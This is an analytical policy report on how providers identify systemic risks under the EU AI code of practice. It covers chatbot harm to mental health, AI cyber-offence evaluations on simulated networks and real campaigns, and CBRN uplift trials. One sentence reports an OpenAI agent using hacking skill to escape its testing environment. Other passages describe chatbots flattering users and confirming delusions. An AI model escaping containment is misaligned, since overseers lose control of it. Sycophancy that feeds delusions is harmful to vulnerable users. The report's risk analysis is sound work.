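| Affordances and context | Weak protection | Safeguards that attackers can remove; a model that outsiders can steal; poor infrastructure security |
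| Affordances and context | Users and surroundings | Number of users; balance between attackers and defenders; vulnerability of the environment; use for unsuitable tasks |

The code treats tendencies separately from abilities because a model can have either without much of the other. For example, a model may write convincing lies whenever a user requests them but never deceive the user, while a less capable model may make up facts unprompted.

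Testers also need different methods for capabilities and propensities. To find out what a model can do, they try to get its best performance by adding tools, computing power and further training, and they can learn a lot from a single success. To find out what it tends to do, they need to run a large number of ordinary conversations and count how often it misbehaves. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in a million conversations, a test of a few thousand will probably miss it, but a service with 200 million conversations a day will produce about 200 such replies daily.

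Affordances and context determine how much harm an ability or a tendency can do. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), which asks whether benchmark scores can show compliance with the Act, describes capabilities such as writing code as independent of context, but the harm they can do still depends on it. For example, a model skilled at hacking can't attack anyone without an internet connection, but it can if it has a connection, a budget and ten thousand copies of itself. Many sources in all three lists apply especially to agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) singles out adaptive learning and coordination failures or collusion with other AI systems as closely matching the problems agents pose.

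Three of the 14 capabilities (hacking, CBRN and manipulation) also appear among the four specified risks. They are listed twice because a capability is only part of a risk. Testers measure the capability in the model, but the risk also depends on who would use it, against whom, and how well the victims could defend themselves. One capability can also contribute to several risks. Hacking skill helps criminals, but an OpenAI agent also used it to get out of its testing environment in the summer of 2026, which is relevant to loss of control. Listing these capabilities twice is a problem only if a provider treats a score on a hacking test as its whole assessment of cyber risk.

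### From candidate risks to a list

Measure 2.1 turns these lists into a procedure with four steps.

1. **Compile candidates.** The signatory goes through the five types and writes down every risk that could stem from its model and could be systemic.
2. **Analyse them.** It examines each candidate's nature and sources.
3. **Decide.** On the basis of this analysis, it identifies which candidates are systemic.
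4. **Add the specified risks.** Cyber offence, CBRN risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation join the list whatever the outcome of the third step.

For the first step, a signatory must take account of general evidence, such as research papers, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts or vulnerable groups. It must also use what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, so it can't ignore an accident just because it happened to a competitor. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the scientific panel, and other bodies that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. This lets the AI Office bring a new risk to every signatory's attention without amending the code, although each signatory still decides for itself in the third step.

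That third step is the least developed. The code explains at length what a signatory should consider, but gives no rule for using those considerations to reach a yes-or-no decision.

Under Measure 2.2, the signatory then writes scenarios describing how each risk on its list, including the four specified ones, might become actual harm. It chooses how many scenarios to write and in how much detail, provided that the result is "appropriate". The signatory must base its risk models on these scenarios. Its testers must also be at least as good at drawing out the AI model's abilities as the attackers in the scenarios would be, so a company that imagines only unskilled attackers will test only for what such attackers can do.

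Outsiders have had little chance to check this work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares company policies with the code, found no lists of risk scenarios in the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though Meta's included some. The AI Office sees more than the public because signatories must report the results of their risk modelling to it.

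### A worked example: long conversations and mental health

Suppose a provider is about to release a conversational model that 50 million people in the EU will use. Many will talk to it for hours at a time, for company or emotional support. Could the harm to their mental health be a systemic risk?

Risks to mental health are among the drafters' examples, so they go on the compiled list of candidate risks. There is also evidence of harm. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes documented cases in which chatbots gave calorie-restriction advice to people seeking help with an eating disorder, confirmed the paranoid beliefs of users with psychiatric conditions, and romanticised reunion after death to users who were already delusional. Other users became emotionally dependent on AI companions and were distressed when the companions' behaviour changed.

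*Technological folie à deux* (2025) proposes that conversation with a chatbot amplifies a user's beliefs through a feedback loop. It predicts the greatest danger for people already vulnerable to mental illness and subtler effects on everyone else, but describes this risk profile as theoretical.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), specialist chatbots can also bring small to moderate improvements in managing depression, partly because they are available around the clock. This is only weak reassurance about a general model that nobody designed for that purpose. The report also describes a test of how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respond to questions related to suicide. All three reliably refused to answer the most dangerous questions, but they differed on medium-risk ones, such as the easiest way to buy a gun.

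Case reports are enough for this step because they show that the harm can happen, though not how often. They also can't show how much of the harm the chatbot causes, since people who are already unwell may be more likely to use one.

**Analysing the nature of the risk.** The hardest condition to assess is whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, because people can also become attached to quite simple chatbots. Hacker and colleagues conclude, somewhat reluctantly, that under the current Act a risk qualifies if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in weaker ones. To test this, the provider could have the same simulated users, modelled on real patients, hold long conversations with the new model and with an older one, then ask clinicians to rate the results. Either model might do worse. The new one remembers more, argues better and is more pleasant to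 talk to, but it may also detect a crisis sooner and suggest getting help. Hacker and colleagues find the same difficulty with false statements, which become rarer as models improve but may also become more convincing.

To judge whether the impact is significant, the provider needs a rate of harm. Among 50 million users, a rate of one serious harm per 10,000 users each year would mean 5,000 people harmed, while a rate of one in a million would mean 50. These two rates are hard to distinguish with the evidence so far, and the code has no figure that settles whether either is significant.

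The provider can more easily show that the risk spreads across the value chain. It can run the same conversations in the companion apps, fitness apps and search tools that other companies build on its model, and check whether the behaviour persists.

Of the contributing characteristics, dependence on reach clearly applies to this risk. Speed applies in part, because one update can change how the model treats every user overnight, even if the harm to any one of them takes weeks. Whether the harm can be reversed varies, since suicide is irreversible but people can often recover from dependence. There is little sign that the harm cascades or that a few people cause a disproportionate amount of it. Whether the risk depends on the model's capabilities remains an open question.

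The capability that contributes to this risk is persuasion. The relevant propensities include unreliable performance, which may get worse late in a long conversation, and disregard for human values. The circumstances include the number of users, a vulnerable social environment and the use of a general model as a therapist. Probably the most important source is the model's habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. This is not one of the ten listed propensities, so the provider would have to add it. To analyse these sources well, the provider would need transcripts of long conversations, because short question-and-answer tests would show very little.

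Two careful providers could reach different conclusions when deciding whether a risk is systemic. Provider A finds that users spend much longer with its new model than with the old one, and that the new one confirms delusions more often in simulations. It also follows the drafters' precautionary recital, under which providers should extrapolate current adoption rates when identifying risks, so it expects far more people to use chatbots for company. It concludes that the risk is systemic. Provider B runs similar tests and finds that its new model handles crises better than the old one. It accepts that some users will be harmed but concludes that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities.

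Providers A and B might both be right, because their models differ. But they could also interpret identical results differently. If the new model did slightly worse than the old one, Provider A might call the difference significant and Provider B might attribute it to chance.

If the risk is systemic, Provider A writes scenarios. In one, a man with undiagnosed psychosis talks to the model for four hours every night, and over three weeks its replies come to support his belief that his neighbours are spying on him. In another, a girl with anorexia gets meal plans from a fitness app built on the model. The provider then has to test for these outcomes, estimate their probability and severity, and keep monitoring after release. The testing team needs people who know the field, in this case clinicians as well as engineers. Independent evaluators must normally run their own tests too.

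Provider A must also say what level of risk it would accept. The systemic risk tiers fit badly here, because signatories must define them by capabilities, and this harm comes largely from a tendency of the model. For risks outside the specified four, signatories may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable. Provider A might require that the model confirm a delusion in fewer than one in 1,000 simulated long conversations. If the model fails, the provider has to fix or restrict it before going ahead.

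If the risk is not systemic, Provider B has none of these duties under the code. It must still report a death to the AI Office within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to someone's mental health within 15 days. Those incidents then count as evidence the next time it looks for risks. This process can miss harm that nobody reports. A user who gradually stops seeing friends and can't sleep without talking to the chatbot may never appear in a hospital record or a newspaper, and the code doesn't require Provider B to look for such people.

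The specified risk of harmful manipulation would not usually fill this gap, because it concerns strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. The Digital Services Act might fill it, but only for the services within the Act's scope. The Act already covers serious harm to mental well-being, and *Between Search and Platform* (2026) argues that OpenAI would have to assess such risks if the Act applied to ChatGPT.

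If the comparison between the new model and the old one is inconclusive, Provider A's answer is better, because signatories have agreed to resolve doubts about Appendix 1 in light of the probability and severity of harm, and the possible harm here includes deaths. If the comparison clearly shows no difference, Provider B is right about the law. It is still strange that a model could harm 5,000 people a year and pose no systemic risk simply because a weaker model would have harmed just as many. This is a defect in Article 3(65) that providers can't fix by taking more care.

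### "Significant" without a number

Several lawyers predicted this kind of uncertainty. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes uncertainty permanent by turning systemic risk into a flexible legal category. In a paper discussed in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, Karathanasis asks whether providers will exploit vague terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact".

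One option is to stop asking about significance at this stage. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology, argues that once the Commission has designated a model, its systemic risks are significant by nature and need no further narrowing. This would be simple, but it doesn't help a provider decide which of its model's many risks are systemic. Article 3(65) also requires the risk itself to have a significant impact.

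The code could instead set a numerical threshold for severe harm. Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's own framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Two companies using that figure would at least be applying the same standard. But estimates for a new risk may range from 50 victims to 5,000, and the provider still couldn't determine whether the risk met a threshold within that range. A threshold as high as OpenAI's would also exclude harm to mental health, however many people suffered it, unless it caused thousands of deaths or enormous economic damage. So the drafters were probably right not to set a number. Worked examples from the AI Office would be more useful, and signatories have already agreed to read the chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance.

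The discretion is harder to defend because the provider pays for any extra tests. Hacker and colleagues doubt that risks outside the specified four will get much attention in practice. Company policies give this some support. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison, none of the five published frameworks has mental health among its main risks. Most of those frameworks predate the code or appeared within weeks of it, so they show which risks companies chose to consider when nobody required them to look further, not how companies apply Measure 2.1.

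The AI Office can only partly check these choices. Signatories must describe how they searched for risks across the five types and justify their account of the risks they found, but they have no express duty to list the candidates they rejected or explain why. Provider B could meet the reporting duty by describing its method well, without mentioning that it had considered mental health and dropped it. Outside evaluators wouldn't catch the omission either, a problem CDT had warned about in the third draft. A short written reason for every rejected example would add perhaps a few pages per model and help the AI Office see where to ask questions.

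## Cyber offence

Every signatory must assess cyber offence as a systemic risk and decide how much help with attacks is too much. Testers can study that question more directly than harm to mental health, because they can build a practice network, let a model attack it and see whether it gets in.

### The definition

Samwald and colleagues define cyber offence as risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". The definition has several parts:

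- **Enabling.** Neither the provider nor the model has to carry out the attack. It is enough that the model makes one possible, or much easier, for someone else.
- **Large-scale and sophisticated.** A million crude attempts to guess passwords are large-scale but not sophisticated. A clever break-in at one small firm is sophisticated but not large-scale.
- **Critical systems.** These include critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The word "including" means that attacks on ordinary businesses can count too.
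- **Lower barriers to entry.** People who could not have carried out an attack before now can.
- **Greater impact.** People who could already attack do more damage, for example because a model finds flaws for them or repeats an attack against more targets.

The last two must be "significant", but the definition gives no number and no baseline. If a provider compares its new model with rival models already on the market, it may find that each release adds little, even though attackers with today's models can do far more than attackers with none. It will find a large effect if it instead compares attackers using the model with unaided attackers.

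The code covers attacks on the model itself separately, through its security measures. For those measures, it describes an outside group as capable as ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the operation. Such attacks are still relevant to cyber offence, because someone who steals a model that is good at hacking can remove its safeguards.

Ordinary online fraud mostly falls outside the definition as well. A scammer who uses a chatbot to write messages that persuade pensioners to send money is attacking people, not computers. The distinction is less clear when the message is used to break into a network. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* covers the annual report of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways,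 including phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files.

### More attacks, or worse ones

The total harm from cyberattacks depends on the number of attacks, their success rate and the damage each successful one does. A model can raise any of these. Suppose a gang has the staff to attack 100 companies a year and gets into five. With a model doing the routine work, the gang attacks 10,000. The attacks are cruder and only 1% succeed, but the gang now has 100 victims instead of five.

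A model could also make attacks more severe by helping a skilled group break into a well-protected target that it could not have reached alone. A provider needs different tests for these two dangers. The test for the gang needs to measure how cheaply and reliably the model works against weak targets, while the test for the skilled group needs to measure the model's best performance against a strong one.

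### Tests of single skills

The simplest tests give a model one self-contained problem, such as finding the weakness in a small program. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden "flag" from the target system. These simple tests are easy to repeat and score, but they can't show whether a model could carry out a whole attack.

Scores have risen quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives OpenAI's results on one such exercise as 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks in a separate set used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation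 of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Some tests can already no longer measure improvement in the most capable models. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on it, according to Cybersecurity360's *Zero-day, exploit e sandbox*.

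The code allows signatories to do less work on a model that is no riskier than one they have already assessed and found acceptable. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks. If the old model scores 100%, any new model meets that condition, however much better it is at hacking. Other conditions should stop such a model from qualifying, including that the benchmarks be state of the art, but they rely more on the provider's judgement.

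AISI also uses single-skill tasks to estimate the pace of progress. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 had revised this to 4.7 months. Over a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 at the faster one. By May, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster one.

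These figures are imprecise. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates of how long the others take. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks are now too short to measure its limit. AISI also caps how much text a model can process per task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates the newest models' abilities.

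The trend is more reliable than any single figure. The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's tests of general software work.

A doubling time of 4.7 months means almost a sixfold increase in a year. Signatories must review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, which would be too slow on its own, but the code also requires an earlier review when a model's capabilities change materially. On these figures, that will happen often. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and a trend like AISI's is one of the few things they can base this on.

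### Simulated networks

A real attack involves many steps, and a model that is good at each of them may still fail to complete it. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will complete a 32-step attack 19% of the time. Testers therefore build simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, where a model must plan a long operation and recover when something goes wrong.

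AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office part of the network rather than on the industrial equipment. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both ranges.

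| Range | AISI's report | Model | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
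| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones may be partly luck, since three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The first completion of Cooling Tower is more informative, and it came from an update rather than a new product. A provider that tests only when it launches a newly named model would miss such a jump. The code addresses this by requiring lighter tests throughout a model's life.

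Those two ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a route in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, counts twelve successes in twelve completed runs and adds that an unrelated fault cut one further run short.

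GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. At $168 each, a thousand runs would cost $168,000, a small sum for a criminal group or a government.

The test differed from a real attack in several ways, so its result should not be read as a forecast. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A set-up mistake also gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it did not give them any passwords. One standard protection was off, and the network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services. Most importantly, nobody was monitoring the network, whereas a real company's security staff could notice an attacker at any point during 15 hours inside its systems. The NCSC said the result does not show that a model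 could evade a capable security team.

But many organisations have no such team. The NCSC also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's view that the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results. Under the code, the help a model gives a human attacker is at least as important as what it does alone, but AISI did not measure that help.

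### Attacks outside the laboratory

Records of actual misuse show what attackers achieve against real defences and with a model's safeguards switched on. But much misuse goes unrecorded, because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, and a provider can see only the misuse of its own services.

The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few key decisions. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up login details, so the attackers had to check its work.

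This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and it doesn't establish whether the group could have done the same without AI. Even so, the operation fits the code's definition well because it was fairly sophisticated, had many targets and needed much less human labour than usual. It also shows that a model doesn't have to be reliable to be useful to an attacker.

More recent attacks look cruder. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Some of them knocked services offline or gave attackers a foothold. The attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the tools gave the attackers no abilities beyond those of ordinary criminals.

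These attacks are large-scale, but many are not sophisticated, so a strict reader could exclude them from cyber offence in the code's sense. The better reading includes them where the scale itself does serious damage, because the code lists "attack scaling" as one way for a model to increase the impact of an attack. A provider that looked only for sophisticated attacks would miss much of what the NCSC has seen.

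Evidence of AI's role in particular incidents is often weak. In late November 2026, a cyberattack disrupted some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but investigators had not finished their work, and the government had not named the tools. The Jakarta Post also lists the European Commission and the Canadian government among recent targets of AI-assisted attacks, but does not say how much AI contributed.

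### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

A company needs thresholds to turn this evidence into decisions. OpenAI sets its main ones in its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if it can either develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using flaws that nobody has yet fixed or disclosed ("zero-days"), or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites.

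According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a "Critical" model can, without a person guiding it, find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a "High" model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

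OpenAI's models went from the first level to the second in about seven months:

- **February 2026:** OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution. It was the first model it had launched at that level for cybersecurity.
- **7 August:** It announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it was still developing, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules.
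- **1 September:** OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the first model to reach Critical.
- **3 September:** It released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful use.

OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do before safeguards are applied. The company decides whether to release a model based on whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, which is why it could release one two days after putting it in the most dangerous category. The code's risk tiers work in much the same way.

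The Critical rating rested on OpenAI's own tests. Cybersecurity360 reports that Astra found and exploited new flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system during those tests. A company might overrate its model to advertise it or underrate it to avoid delays, so outside evidence is valuable. Zero Energy provides some. AISI gave the models only an objective, and they worked out their own way through a hardened network, which is close to the second half of the Critical definition. This only partly supports the rating, because no one was defending the network.

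OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for the EU, copies the code's definition of cyber offence almost word for word and adds three tiers. The top tier matches Critical. A model reaches the middle tier if it gives small organisations substantial help by removing the bottlenecks that stop them from attacking on a larger scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". This usefully turns the code's "significantly lowering the barriers" into something a tester can check.

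The document also counts as severe any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. This threshold suits an attack on a power grid better than the pattern the NCSC describes. If a model helped with 5,000 attacks costing $1 million each, the damage would total $5 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is broad enough to cover such a case, but a per-incident threshold would not prompt anyone to add up the losses.

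These thresholds may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework.

### The same skill in defenders' hands

Finding a flaw in a program is the same task whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. A high score on a capability test may therefore mean more help for defenders or for attackers, depending on who has access to the model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice accounts for this by listing the "offence-defence balance" among the sources of risk, including the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse a model.

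Defenders have some advantages. A software company has full access to its own code, which an attacker lacks, so it can search for flaws before releasing a product, and one fix can protect every customer. Providers can also give defenders the strongest models first. In May 2026 AISI wrote that defenders had reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, though it gave no figures for these advances to compare with its success rates for attacks. OpenAI has been reporting the flaws that Astra found to the organisations responsible for the software.

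Attackers, however, need only one way in, and finding more flaws doesn't protect organisations that leave them unfixed. The NCSC's annual report attributes much of the damage to years of neglected maintenance and missing basic protections. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, which is difficult for a hospital or a small water company.

Restricting access is the obvious way to favour defenders, but according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its limits on Astra also block some legitimate security work. A two-person firm that looks after the computers of local clinics may be unable to prove that it deserves full access, though a large bank probably could.

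Restrictions also give only temporary protection. The NCSC, citing AISI, estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are 4 to 6 months behind the frontier. It expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. From then on, anyone could run such a model without the provider's safeguards or monitoring. Because cyber offence is on the compulsory list, signatories would still have to assess it, even if the danger were no longer specific to the most advanced models.

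The balance between attack and defence will probably differ between targets. Large software companies that can find and distribute fixes quickly may have an advantage over attackers. The prospects are worse for energy companies and other critical services, where ITPro describes old systems that were not designed to be connected to the internet and are often difficult to update. The code's definition singles out critical systems, so a provider should judge the balance by how well the weakest of them can be defended. An average over all targets would hide where an attack would do the most harm.

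## Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks

Testers cannot stage a practice biological attack the way they can a cyberattack, and real biological attacks are too rare to provide much data. There is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project by itself, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. Researchers therefore study safer tasks that resemble parts of biological-weapons work, and most disputes in this area are about how much the results prove.

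### The definition

Samwald and colleagues define this category as risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) "attacks or accidents". As with cyber offence, a model can contribute by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious people or significantly increasing the harm they can do. It can help at any of six stages: design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use. A model that can't help with laboratory work might still help someone acquire a material, so testing one stage doesn't rule out risks at the other five.

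The definition covers "weapons or materials", so it includes materials that are dangerous before anyone makes them into a weapon, such as a stolen radioactive source. It excludes conventional weapons, including conventional explosives. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research which found that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots for tasks such as designing explosive devices. Although such devices fall outside the category, the finding is good evidence that violent groups want this kind of help.

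The word "accidents" extends the category to people who mean no harm. Suppose a vaccine researcher asks a model how to handle a sample, and the model confidently recommends too little containment. A filter for malicious requests won't catch this, because the request was legitimate and the error was in the answer. Nearly all published testing is about deliberate misuse, so providers have much less evidence about accidents.

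The code's definition covers cyber-attacks only if they are "large-scale" and "sophisticated", but it sets neither condition for CBRN attacks. A crude chemical attack on one building therefore fits the wording, although a provider may still set its risk tiers at a much higher level of harm.

### Why the four go together, and why testers mostly study biology

Armed forces and emergency planners grouped these weapons together long before today's AI, because each lets a few people harm a great many. Recital 110 and some US state laws on frontier AI also group them, and the code's drafters had to take international approaches into account.

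An attacker faces quite different obstacles with each type of weapon. Nuclear weapons need scarce material that governments guard, and a model can't supply it. Biological weapons depend more on knowledge and skill, and a model might supply some of both. Some pathogens also spread from person to person, so the harm can go far beyond the people first exposed. Chemical weapons don't spread this way, but a private group has already used one. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

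Developers' testing reflects these differences. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical document published alongside the model, has one page on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks combined and about twelve on biological risks. The imbalance is also partly due to secrecy, because governments classify much of the information that testers would need to ask about when assessing nuclear risks. The code allows "proxy evaluations for classified materials", in which testers substitute other questions for the secret ones.

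Concentrating tests on biology is sensible, but finding low biological risk is weak evidence that chemical risk is low. A provider that reports an acceptable level of "CBRN risk" may have properly tested only one of the four risks.

### How testers measure uplift

Uplift is the difference a model makes to what people can do. If 10% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone and 14% succeed with the internet and a model, the uplift is 4 percentage points, or 1.4-fold. The ratio means little without the starting rate, because a rise from 50% to 70% is also 1.4-fold but would add five times as many capable people.

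**Knowledge tests** are the cheapest method. Testers ask a model difficult questions and compare its answers with those of experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). Newer tests require models to carry out several steps with software tools, and *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models match or exceed experts on these too.

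Such tests were most useful when models did badly, because a model that knows less than the experts probably can't replace them. Models now do well, but a high score doesn't show whether a model could help a novice in the lab. The tests don't check whether a novice would understand the answers, and they don't require anyone to handle living cells.

In **expert red-teaming**, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful it would be. They can ask follow-up questions and notice dangers that no prepared test covers. But unlike a novice, they already know which answers are wrong. There is also usually no comparison group, so an expert's judgement that a model is useful doesn't measure how much better anyone would do with it than without it.

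Of these methods, only **controlled trials** measure uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare the results. Many trials stop at a written plan, which can convince a grader and still fail in practice. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had published a human trial. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon.

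Other trials used real tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices did not get as much from them as they could have.

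### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

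Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

On individual tasks, people with models did somewhat better, with higher success rates on four of the five. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of those without models, though even this fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. People with models also got further through the work at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models make people 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could make people anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely. The researchers chose this analysis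 after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from models, so its main result does not show that they don't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but both groups did far worse. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. The result does make a very large effect unlikely, at least for these people and these models.

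The trial could overstate or understate the real danger. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to find, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. On the other hand, participants worked only four hours a day and could not study at home, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. A determined group would have more time and might learn to use the models better.

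### What has changed since 2025

The low success rates seemed to support the idea that "tacit knowledge", the practical skill people gain only by doing, protects us from novices. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) checks this against the participants' chat logs and notebooks. For one task, it examines the choice of materials and method, which people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials, but only 29 of them used a combination that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

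Much of the failure came from wrong choices that the models had often encouraged. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift today, but it is still a prediction, and some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work anyway.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and calls inexperience a weak security strategy. The trial partly supports this, because more than half of the people without models grew cells, which experts had expected to be hard. But over 90% of both groups failed to complete the core sequence. Inexperience is still an obstacle, though probably a smaller one than the headline result suggested.

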